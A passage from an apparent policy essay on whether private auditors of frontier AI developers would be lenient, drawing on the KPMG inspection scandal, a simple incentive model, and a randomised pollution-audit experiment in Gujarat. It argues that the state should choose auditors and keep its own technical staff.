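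Inspection hasn't made auditing reliable, though. The board found serious deficiencies in 39 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2024, although it chooses many of them because they are risky. Inspectors can also be compromised. The audit firm KPMG hired staff from the board, obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect, and paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the resulting case.

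### Would paid auditors be lenient?

Suppose an auditor has n clients of equal value. If it reports a serious problem, it loses that client. If it hides the problem and the regulator finds out, it loses its licence and all n clients. Let c be the chance that the regulator finds out. Honesty is then the cheaper choice when

c > 1 ÷ n

An auditor with 100 clients has reason to be honest if the regulator catches just over 1 percent of cover-ups. If the auditor's only clients are three frontier developers, the regulator has to catch more than 33 percent. Repeating one audit in five would not be enough, so the regulator would have to check more audits or add a large fine.

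A large auditor can still be lenient if its staff have different interests from the firm. Enron provided less than 1 percent of Arthur Andersen's revenue, so the firm had little reason to risk its business to keep Enron as a client. But Enron mattered far more to the partners in Houston who handled the account.

An experiment in India tested what happens when the client no longer chooses the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report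 that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI safety. A second instrument can measure the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether Larkfield's test was thorough enough. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which suggests lawmakers expected gaps in those standards.

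Supporters of private auditing make a good case that it helps with the hiring problem, because audit firms can pay market salaries, recruit foreigners and hire quickly when the technology changes. An evaluator who has worked with several developers can also recognise when one of them is doing unusually little. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argues that California had to act because the federal government would not. Jimmy Farrell, quoted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, recommends combining British-style technical expertise and outside evaluations with the EU's legal powers, because testing in the UK depends on developers' goodwill.

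Critics reply that audit firms would compete with regulators for the same few experts. If an audit firm offered $400,000 to a specialist who earns $120,000 at the AI Office, compulsory audits could leave the Office with even fewer people to check the results. Over several years, steady demand for audits might attract more people to the field, but Illinois needs its first auditors in 2028.

### What the state has to keep

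The state should choose the auditor, or at least approve the choice and any decision to replace the auditor. Developers can still pay for audits through a compulsory fee paid into a central fund. In Illinois, the most useful change would be to send the full report to the Attorney General and the developer at the same time. Trade secrets would be safe if officials kept the report confidential, as they already must with other filings.

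Private firms can run tests, read logs and inspect security. A public authority should decide what counts as an adequate test, because auditors who depend on developers for work have a reason to set a low standard. The authority also needs the power to demand evidence from companies that refuse to cooperate. Only the authority can impose a fine or order a model off the market, and it must be able to explain that decision in court without relying entirely on a contractor's opinion.

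The regulator therefore still needs its own engineers. If it supervised ten developers, four people could repeat two audits a year, and a few more could read the other eight reports and follow up on whistleblower tips. A contested court case would need several more people, however good the auditor's report was.
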